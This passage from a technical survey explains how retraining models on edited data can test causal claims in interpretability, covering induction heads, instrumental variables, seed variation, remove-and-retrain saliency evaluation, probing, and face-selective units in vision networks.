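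Even a constraint that works as intended doesn't show which part of the training data produces the mechanism. Chen and colleagues used the same text in every run, so their results cannot show what in the text makes syntactic attention form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a method that is closer to changing the data. It leaves out of the loss every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. These tokens make up about 32% of the training text. They stay in the model's input, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting them.

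## What a training edit can establish and what confounds it

A hypothetical experiment could test whether induction heads form because text repeats itself. Researchers would train 25 small language models on ordinary text and another 25 on a version of it without repeated passages. They would then look for induction heads in all 50 models and measure how often each model completes a phrase that occurred earlier in the prompt.

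The edit could affect the test along two routes:

- repetition in the training text → induction heads → completed phrases
- repetition in the training text → memorised phrases → completed phrases

The lower route bypasses the heads. A model trained on a stock phrase often enough can complete it from memory, and the repeated passages contained many stock phrases.

### A difference between populations of runs

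Suppose 24 of the 25 unedited models have induction heads, but only 2 of the 25 edited ones do. Then the edit lowered the chance that a training run produces these heads from about 96% to about 8%. This result compares two ways of training, but it doesn't explain why any particular model has the heads, including the two that formed them despite the edit.

Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training procedure as a distribution over policies, with each run sampling one policy. They trained groups of ten agents that differed only in incidental details such as the seed, using eight algorithms and three Atari games. They then altered the games, for example by removing a shelter in Space Invaders, and compared the agents' actions. Agents with high scores often chose different actions, and agents in the highest-scoring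 groups typically agreed less than those in middling groups. A claim about what a kind of training produces therefore needs evidence from several runs, even if every run earns the same reward.

The edit can count as evidence even if it doesn't eliminate the induction heads. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrain language models on altered text and define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. A larger change in behaviour indicates a stronger effect. By this definition, repetition can be a cause of induction heads without being the only one.

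### From the edit to the behaviour

The experiment directly tests whether repetition in the training text affects head formation and phrase completion, because the researchers controlled the repetition and measured both. It doesn't directly test whether the heads complete the phrases, because the researchers never varied the heads independently of the text.

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they ask how a treatment works. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) discusses an experiment in which people read a news story about immigration. Those who saw a negative story with a picture of a Latino man were the most anxious and most opposed to immigration. This doesn't show that anxiety caused the opposition, since people prone to anxiety might oppose immigration for other reasons.

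Imai and colleagues split the total effect into an indirect part, which runs through the intermediate variable, and a direct part, which covers every other route. Let B(1, M₁) be the behaviour of an edited model with the mechanism it actually developed, and B(0, M₀) the same for an unedited model. Then

B(1, M₁) − B(0, M₀) = [B(1, M₁) − B(1, M₀)] + [B(1, M₀) − B(0, M₀)]

The first bracket is the indirect effect and the second is the direct effect. Both contain B(1, M₀), the behaviour of an edited model with the mechanism it would have had without the edit. No training run produces such a model. Imai and colleagues show that if the mechanism and the behaviour are each either present or absent, randomising only the treatment is never enough to determine even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

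Economists often handle this with instrumental variables, a method that Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces to the 1920s. One use is in medical trials where some patients don't take their assigned drug. Patients who take it may differ in many ways from those who don't, but the researchers offered it at random. They can therefore divide the offer's effect on health by its effect on whether patients take the drug.

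In the experiment with repeated text, the edit corresponds to the offer and the heads to the drug. If the edit lowers the success rate on the phrase test from 90% to 35%, the calculation is

(90 − 35) / (96 − 8) = 55 / 88 = 0.625

Having induction heads would then raise the success rate by an average of 62.5 percentage points among models in which the edit determined whether the heads formed. This assumes that the edit never causes heads to form in a model that would otherwise have had none.

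The calculation attributes all 55 points to the heads, which is correct only if the edit affects phrase completion solely through them. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction, and *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) likens it to a missing arrow in a causal diagram. It is doubtful here because the edit may also affect completion through memorised phrases. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use genetic variants as natural experiments. According to *Genetic markers as instrumental variables*, they can never be certain that a variant affects the outcome only through the trait they are studying, so they have to judge from the available evidence. With neural networks the evidence can be much better, because researchers can remove the mechanism and see how much of the edit's effect remains.

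### Crossing the edit with an ablation

A two-by-two design tests both groups of models twice, once intact and once with the induction heads ablated. The table shows the average success rate on the phrase test.

| | Heads intact | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 90% | 30% |
| Text without repetition | 35% | 30% |

With the heads ablated, the edited and unedited models both complete 30% of the phrases, presumably from memory, so all 55 points of the edit's effect depend on the heads. Ablation lowers the unedited models' completion rate by 60 points on average. Only 96% of those models have the heads, so the average drop among the models that do is 62.5 points, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

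Now suppose the last figure is 5% instead of 30%. The edit then lowers the success rate by 25 points even without the heads, so it must also act by another route, most likely the loss of the stock phrases. Ablating the heads still lowers the edited models' success rate by 30 points. If the drop is 62.5 points in each model that has the heads, about 12 of the 25 edited models must have them. The instrumental-variable calculation would now give 55 / 48, or about 115 points, which is impossible for a success rate. That result would expose the false assumption that the edit acts only through the heads, but a weaker second route would give a believable wrong answer.

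Even the clean result in the table has another explanation. The edited models might have working induction heads whose output the later layers ignore. Ablation would then have little effect on them, as in the table, although the formation claim would be false. More generally, Imai and colleagues point out that manipulating an intermediate variable can have different effects in the two groups even if the treatment didn't change the variable. The researchers therefore also have to measure the heads themselves, for example with the prefix-matching score.

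The ablation must not do anything else to the model either. If it damages the network so badly that every model scores 30%, the two groups will look the same whatever the edit did. Ablating an equal number of other heads would reveal this problem. Networks are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can ablate a copy and keep the original intact, whereas a person who has taken part in one experiment may behave differently in the next.

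### Edits that separate rival accounts

Patching cannot distinguish between explanations of how a mechanism formed if they describe the same finished network. For example, induction heads might form because repeated text rewards copying, or they might be a by-product of heads that track the previous token, which form because they help with grammar. The heads copy from earlier text under both explanations, so both fit every patching result. Training a model on text without repetition could distinguish them, because the model should develop few induction heads under the first explanation but about the usual number under the second.

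Shuffling all the words in the training text would not distinguish between the two accounts. It would destroy both the grammar and the repetition, so the heads would disappear under either account.

When rival accounts disagree about what part of a model does at runtime, testing the model on new inputs is usually better than retraining it. To find out whether a unit in a CoinRun agent responds to coins or to having overshot something, researchers can build levels where only one of the two occurs. Retraining would produce a different unit, whose behaviour would be only indirect evidence about the old one.

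### Other things the edit changes

Deleting every document that contains repeated passages would remove a lot of poetry, legal text and computer code. If induction heads then failed to form, the reason might be the missing code rather than the missing repetition. With matched replacement, researchers instead replace each repeated passage with text of the same length and kind and with similar word frequencies. They can also add a sham edit, a control edit of the same size and kind that leaves the property under test unchanged. Here, they could replace the same number of non-repeating passages in the same documents.

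Nadkarni and colleagues keep the edit small by starting from the test. They choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that seem relevant to those items, and alter only those documents, changing anything from a few tokens to the whole document. The right documents are hard to find because "Paris" and "France" can occur in the same document without any statement that Paris is the capital, and other documents may express the fact in words the search misses. Missed documents make the measured effect too small. Test items unrelated to the altered documents are another useful control, because a drop on those items as well suggests general damage to the model.

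An experiment can avoid training from scratch by loading a checkpoint and the optimiser's state, then repeating the next stretch of training on the same batches in the same order, changing only the chosen documents. The original and edited runs then share everything up to the edit. The optimiser's state typically includes running averages of earlier updates, and resetting them would disturb training. If the attention heads being studied had already formed at that checkpoint, the experiment tests only whether they persist. It also needs a rerun without the edit, since reruns can differ even on identical data, and items chosen because the original model got them right will tend to look worse in any rerun.

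An edit can also make the task harder, so that the network has learned less by the time researchers examine it. Timing matters because some parts of a network form quickly. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention to the previous token in four sizes of the language model Pythia, with nine seeds each. This attention rose sharply between about 500 and 2,000 steps in a run of 143,000. If researchers checked only one checkpoint in that window, a slight delay would look as if the attention pattern had failed to form.

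Researchers should compare the models trained on edited and unedited text throughout training, both after equal numbers of steps and at equal loss on the same unedited text. Both comparisons are needed because the edit affects how quickly the loss falls. The model trained on edited text may simply be behind after the same number of steps, and it may have had much more training by the time it reaches the same loss. If the edit removes repetition and also makes the text harder to predict, a sham edit that makes the text equally hard to predict but keeps the repetition would separate the two effects.

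In reinforcement learning, a training edit often changes the best policy. When the coin in CoinRun can be anywhere, the agent has to look for it and sometimes turn back. Any new unit might therefore have formed because the agent needs to search, and might have formed for any object that required searching. A suitable sham edit would leave the coin at the right-hand end but require the agent to fetch a randomly placed key first. If the unit appears in those agents too, varying the coin's position was not necessary to produce it.

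### Data that agents generate themselves

During pretraining, a language model gets the same text whatever it predicts, but an agent in reinforcement learning creates much of its own training data through its actions. A training edit that changes the agent's behaviour therefore also changes where it goes and what it observes, and this new data can change its internals further.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated learning from data collection by training agents in pairs, a method they call tandem learning. An active agent plays an Atari game and learns from its stored experience. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights receives the same training batches in the same order, and never influences them. The method resembles a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements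 of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

The passive agent generally failed to learn properly. After 100 million steps, averaged over 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the game states that came up. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. These agents estimate the future reward of each action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate, so the active agent rarely tries actions that it rates poorly. The passive agent may overrate one of those actions, and it can't correct the mistake because it never tries the action during training. When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the difference between the agents shrank considerably, and at 50% it disappeared.

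In a stricter version, they copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further training, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy started with the same weights as the original, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues suggest using tandem learning to study how a change in the learning algorithm affects a network's representations, without differences in behaviour confounding the result. The same method works for some training edits, such as changing which events earn a reward. Researchers can record an unedited agent's experience and train two passive networks on it, one with the original rewards and one with the new ones. Any systematic difference between the networks cannot come from differences in behaviour, because both learn from the same experience. Both have to be passive because passive learning alone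 makes a large difference. Both may also play badly, so the result may not apply to competent agents. Adding each network's own experience to its training would help, but would bring back the confound.

If the edit changes the levels themselves, the two conditions cannot share one record of experience. Researchers can still train a passive network on experience recorded from the agent in the edited levels and see whether the same mechanism forms. If it does, that data was sufficient and the network did not have to act. This is harder with methods that learn from an agent's own latest actions, which are common in CoinRun, because they cannot use another agent's experience directly.

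### Differences between runs

Researchers can also mistake ordinary variation between seeds for an effect of the edit. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation across 50 language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and the contents of each training batch.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across seeds, but answers to individual questions often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. A claim about which questions a model gets right therefore needs more runs than a claim about its average score.

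Two of the ten largest models had loss spikes and ended up with unusually low accuracy. If one run in five goes wrong like this, a comparison of one edited and one unedited run has a 32% chance of including exactly one bad run. Testing the two models on more prompts wouldn't help, because the comparison would still include only two training runs.

The seed also matters in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes runs that differed only in the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The usual margin of error for a test with 1,000 questions was 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was about twice as large. The researchers had previously been interpreting differences smaller than this. Every measured effect therefore needs to be compared with the differences between unedited runs that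 use different seeds.

An average over runs can also mislead. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which models trained with some random seeds succeed and others fail, with few in between. An average success rate of 35% could mean that every model completes about a third of the phrases, or that about a third of the models complete nearly all of them. In the second case, the edit has changed how often models learn the ability, and the average describes none of them, so researchers should report each run separately.

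The amount of variation between seeds also depends on the stage of training, the size of the model and the words being predicted. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models with different seeds throughout training. The predictions became more alike early on and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. An edit that targets rare words in a small model will probably need more runs than one that targets common words.

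Different seeds already produce different networks, but comparing those networks may not be enough to replace a training edit. Van der Wal and colleagues considered using such comparisons to connect the formation of circuits with phases of training. However, the early phases began at nearly the same step in most runs of a given size, so there may be too little variation to learn from. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

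### Finding the same part in another network

Researchers can say that an edit removed a mechanism only if they would have recognised it in the retrained network. Trott lists five ways that parts of two networks can correspond: they can perform the same function, arise at the same time in training, occupy the same position, connect to the same kinds of parts, or have similar geometry. To count as corresponding, they must at least share a function. Heads that attend to the previous token arose at very consistent times across seeds, but their positions varied. In the smallest model, the strongest such heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Searching only the original head's layer could therefore miss its counterpart in the retrained network.

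The test for whether a model has the part must also be independent of the behaviour the part is meant to explain. If the researchers counted any model that completes repeated phrases as having induction heads, the heads would explain phrase completion by definition. Measuring attention on random tokens avoids this.

Tools fitted to one network can fail on another for reasons unrelated to the edit. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and applied it to models trained with other random seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. From the third layer on, it reconstructed the other models' activity worse than a constant average would have. After McCann rotated the coordinates of their activity to fit the original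 model's, the autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

The second figure makes the features seem to transfer better than they do. In a tiny model, an autoencoder recovered 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. McCann also checked whether each feature was active at the same moments in both Pythia models, and the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. In another test, McCann took directions that represented properties such as positive sentiment in one model and added them to the activity of a model trained from a different seed. They changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in their original model. A strong effect in the edited network therefore doesn't prove that the feature is still there.

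Branching from a shared checkpoint reduces this problem, but not over long stretches of training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single run, the coordinates changed so much that an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint was again worse than a constant average at reconstructing the other's activations. A simple control is to try every tool on an unedited network trained from a new seed. If a tool fails there, its failure on the edited network is not evidence that a mechanism is missing.

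The alternative is to fit a new tool to each network by the same procedure. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activity, but a flexible probe may find the property in any network. Van der Wal and colleagues note that some probes can learn the right labels even from random representations, so they penalised probe complexity and compared their probes with ones fitted to untrained models.

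### Compensation and saturation

An edit can remove a mechanism and leave the behaviour unchanged because the network has learned another way to produce it. Genetic studies have the same problem. *Estimating Marginal Healthcare Costs Using Genetic Variants as Instrumental Variables* explains that development can compensate for a genetic variant's effects, which makes the estimated effect too small. A retrained network can compensate even more than one that has just lost a part, because it can adjust every weight. In the phrase experiment, suppose the edited models scored 88% with their induction heads and 87% without them. The edit would seem to have barely changed the behaviour, but the models would now be producing it by other means. Earlier checkpoints may show a temporary drop before the replacement develops.

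Saturation can hide an effect too. If half the usual number of induction heads is enough for a perfect score, an edit that removes half of them won't affect the score. Similarly, if the score is already near zero, an edit can't lower it much further. Harder test items help, as do continuous measures such as the logit difference. Researchers can also try edits of several sizes, which may show where the behaviour begins to change.

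### Human judgement and predictions in advance

People often have to judge what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If they know which networks had the edit, they may see what they expect. Removing the labels may not be enough, because pictures from levels with coins in unusual places reveal that the agent trained on such levels. Raters should therefore see pictures from the same neutral levels for every network, in random order, and some of the networks should be ones retrained without the edit. Few studies are likely to do this, and the ratings in one prominent CoinRun experiment were not blind.

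Stating predictions in advance prevents researchers from lowering the standard after seeing the result. McCann set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. One limited the difference between the model's predictions and the proposed algorithm's to 0.0001. The measured difference was 0.000174, which McCann reported as a near miss without changing the threshold.

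The model easily passed the other three tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could hardly have failed them. The explanation under test was the trained model itself with labels added, so its weights matched by construction, and the method for predicting the effects of ablations was mathematically almost the same as measuring them. When McCann used the explanation to predict ablation effects in models with other seeds, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99. A prediction for a training edit should therefore specify which part will change, in what direction, by at least how much, and at which checkpoint to measure it. It should also name something that will stay the same, such as the scores on unrelated test items, so that a network that has become worse at everything doesn't count as a success.

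## Retraining classifiers on altered data

Researchers tried altering the training data of image and sentence classifiers early on, because these models need little enough compute to be trained many times. Most of these experiments tested a tool that produces interpretability claims, such as a saliency map or a probe, rather than a claim about one part of a network. If the tool gives the same result whether or not learning a feature helped the network fit its training data, that result is weak evidence about what the network relies on.

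### Blanking the important pixels

A saliency map rates each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for a class would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, which produces cleaner maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images from black to the full image and multiplies the sum by the pixel's value.

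One way to test whether the highest-scoring pixels matter most to a classifier is to blank them and see whether its accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed why this test can mislead. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier that reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from showing the first network a kind of image it had never seen, rather than from the missing information.

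They therefore altered the training images as well, a method they call remove-and-retrain. They used a trained network to compute a saliency map for every training and test image, blanked the highest-scoring pixels, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered training images. They blanked between 10% and 90% of the pixels. If a map is good, blanking its highest-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more than blanking random ones. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels blanked.

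| How they chose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% |

The three basic maps did worse than random blanking and worse than an edge detector that doesn't depend on the network. The gap was wider on a set of bird photographs, with 38% for random blanking and 56% to 60% for the three maps. VarGrad did far better. It computes a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image and scores each pixel by how much its values vary across those maps.

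Hooker and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as the most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12, which made the wrong ranking look right. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they started removing the four informative features.

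This example also shows a limit of the method. All 16 features share a common source of noise, and the best linear model generally uses the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model relied on the 12, so blanking them made it perform worse. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures whether the remaining data is enough to learn the task, not what the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly treats the score mainly as an indicator of how well a map finds the key features of the dataset.

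Redundancy causes the same problem in photographs. If a network recognises a dog by its ears, a map that marks the ears is correct, but a network retrained without ears may learn to use the tail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they blanked different shares of the pixels. The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters, because a single missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the basic maps removed scattered pixels. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that merely smoothing a map improved its score.

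### Information in the shape of the mask

Some maps did worse than random blanking, which redundancy doesn't readily explain. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another reason: the blanked area can itself reveal the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map blanks the object, and the retrained network can classify the picture by the position of the blank patch. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

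They describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the blanked pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the altered image. If the blanked pixels are easy to spot, the altered image already contains the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second. In the left-right example, the first and third terms are zero and all the information comes from the mask.

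Rong and colleagues measured the size of this leak on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy for one of the maps, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, so the comparison with random blanking had put saliency maps at a disadvantage. The leak doesn't always keep accuracy high, however. With VarGrad, accuracy on ImageNet was only 10.4%.

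They fix this by filling in the missing pixels so that the replacements are hard to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The neighbours directly beside, above or below it each have a weight of 1/6, and the diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the resulting equations for all of them together.

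To see whether the repair made the test more consistent, they ranked eight saliency methods twice, removing the most important pixels first in one test and the least important first in the other. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, no better than chance. With the repair, it was 0.61. Before the repair, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, ranked worst of four variants of integrated gradients in the first test and best in the second. After the repair, it ranked best in both.

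The repair also made retraining largely unnecessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. Agreement between rankings doesn't prove that they are correct, and all eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. But for runtime claims, leaving out retraining also means that the test applies to the same network as the saliency map.

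Later evaluations have used this version. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, applied it to three ImageNet classifiers. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead plants a pattern, called a backdoor, in training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Researchers then know which pixels caused that answer and can check whether a saliency map highlights them.

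### Shuffling the labels

A saliency map can look convincing merely because it traces the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by shuffling the labels of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Shuffling destroys the relationship between image and label that a classifier is supposed to learn. They then trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data. The networks could reach this accuracy only by memorising, and they did no better than guessing on new images.

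If a saliency method explains how a network connects images with labels, its map of a given digit should change greatly when the network is trained on random labels instead of the true ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad. So did the maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant. In integrated gradients maps, many scores switched between positive and negative, but the digit remained clearly visible. This is because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which are zero for the black background, so only the digit can show up, whatever the network has learned.

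Adebayo and colleagues use the test only to reject methods. A map that changes may still be wrong, and a small change may just be the usual variation between random seeds.

They also ran a companion test without retraining, comparing a trained network's maps with those it produced after they replaced its weights with random numbers. Guided backpropagation failed that test too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failure may be due to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a map could reasonably highlight the digit for both networks.

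They therefore designed tasks in which the right map was known. In one, some pictures contained a geometric shape as well as a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, each to 99% accuracy. In their example pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation again highlighted the relevant photograph, and did so no worse than the plain gradient.

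Yona and Greenfeld didn't examine the test with shuffled labels, but their objection partly applies to it too. A network that memorises a random label for each digit still has only the digit to use, so a map that marks the digit may be correct. Their own tasks make better training edits, because the claim then implies where the map should move, not just that it should change. However, their evidence is mostly example pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

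Researchers continue to use both tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the version with random weights, which takes less computation because it needs no retraining.

### Decoding a property the task doesn't need

Probes raise a similar problem for language. A small classifier may be able to predict the tense of a sentence from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use tense. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes how Hewitt and Liang correct for overly flexible probes by subtracting a probe's accuracy on a control version of the task from its accuracy on the real task. But this correction doesn't show whether the network needed the property.

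In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for the task by keeping it constant across the training data. Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They built similar training sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

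If networks encode tense because the task requires it, a probe should be much less accurate on the networks trained only on the past tense. The table shows the probe's accuracy for one type of network. Guessing would score 50%. The networks in the first two numeric columns started with word vectors (lists of numbers representing words) already trained on other text, and the rest started with random vectors.

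| Property | Trained vectors, property varied | Trained vectors, property fixed | Random vectors, property varied | Random vectors, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. In the three other types of network Ravichander and colleagues tried, the largest drop with trained word vectors was 2.6 percentage points. The choice of word vectors mattered much more, which suggests that much of what the probe found came from the vectors' earlier training on other text. They also used different words to reveal the property in the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

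Some present-tense pairs probably remained in the edited data, because the rules Ravichander and colleagues used to label tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences. Their artificial task avoids this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half of the strings had the letter c inserted at a random later position, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, although its accuracy was lower for smaller networks.

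These results count against the formation claim that the networks encoded tense because the task required it. They don't rule out that a network trained on mixed tenses uses tense information it would have encoded anyway. Testing whether it does would require intervening on the network's activity, which Ravichander and colleagues recommend as a next step. They add that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

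### Networks that have never seen a face

The experiments so far tested tools, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested a claim about how parts of a network form, namely that units selective for faces arise from seeing faces. They removed every ImageNet picture that contained a human or primate face, including drawings and other artwork. A face-detection program made a first selection, and two people then checked the remaining pictures. After the researchers also dropped classes with too few pictures left, 662,619 of the original 1.28 million training images remained, in 736 classes.

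They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on these pictures and compared it with a standard AlexNet trained on all of ImageNet. They looked for face-selective channels in the last convolutional layer. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. A channel counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. If such channels arise only from seeing faces, the new network should have had none.

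A network trained without faces had two face-selective channels, and the standard network had four. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two. The first network's channels were much less selective than the standard network's, though. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next most effective category, compared with 3.63 times in the standard network. The standard network's most selective channels also responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, as face-selective regions in the human brain do, but the network trained without faces showed no significant difference.

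Xu and colleagues trained new output layers on the networks to test what they could do with faces. The network originally trained without faces recognised 86.5% of face pictures as faces, against 93.9% for the standard one, but it was slightly better at telling 133 people apart (69.3% against 65.9%). The new output layers learned from pictures of faces, so these scores show what the earlier layers made possible, not an ability the network had without any experience of faces.

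The standard network had also trained on almost twice as many pictures and 264 more classes, which could explain some of the difference in selectivity. To control for this, a sham edit would remove the same number of pictures and classes but keep the faces. The finding that face-selective channels can form without training on faces doesn't depend on the comparison between networks.

That finding refutes the claim that a network must be trained on faces to form any face-selective channels, at least by this criterion. Training on faces may still make the channels more selective. Faces may also have helped form the channels in the standard network, since other pictures may produce such channels only when faces are missing, much as a retrained network can develop a substitute for a mechanism that an edit has removed.

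Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may build its response to faces from features it learned from other objects. If so, experience could still be important, and they removed the wrong experience. But this is a new claim about how the response forms, and their experiment didn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to name those features in advance, remove pictures that contain them, and check whether the channels still form.

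Channels that respond to faces might also need no training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, examined 100 versions of AlexNet with random weights. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images. They then trained networks on three sets of pictures and measured how selective the face units were. Selectivity fell below the untrained level after training on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, and also after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them. It rose only when they added more face images. The added faces came from the images used in the study, so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with those pictures.

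Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute that untrained networks have such units. They set a much stricter statistical threshold and checked the units on a second set of images. All 36 trained networks had units that passed for faces, bodies or scenes, but none of the 20 untrained networks did. At a looser threshold, some units appeared in untrained networks, but their preference didn't consistently carry over to the new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that "face-selective" can describe a unit that responds only to faces or one that responds to almost everything and slightly more to faces. The channels that Xu and colleagues found did keep their preference on a second set of images, but their average ratio of 1.29 makes them closer to the second kind.

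*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) supports the idea that other objects can supply the relevant features. Khosla and Wehbe trained networks to predict human brain activity in areas that prefer faces, bodies, words or places. When they left out pictures containing an area's preferred category, the networks mostly still developed the same preference. The researchers conclude that these areas respond to general visual patterns common in the preferred category. However, the networks had an advantage over AlexNet because they learned from the brain responses of people who had seen many faces.

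Monkeys raised without seeing faces and networks trained without them both developed at most a weak preference for faces, and whether that counts as face selectivity depends on the threshold. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised for a year by people who wore masks. Brain scans found no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed. This seems to contradict the results from networks, but Xu and colleagues note that the monkeys' brains still had weak and variable responses that favoured faces.

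## Editing the pretraining text of language models

Pretraining a large language model usually costs too much to repeat for every edit, so researchers either repeat a short stretch of a larger model's training or train small models from scratch on a small corpus.

### Repeating a stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues took the first approach. They edited only the documents that seemed relevant to their test items, then repeated training from a checkpoint. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with openly available training text and checkpoints.

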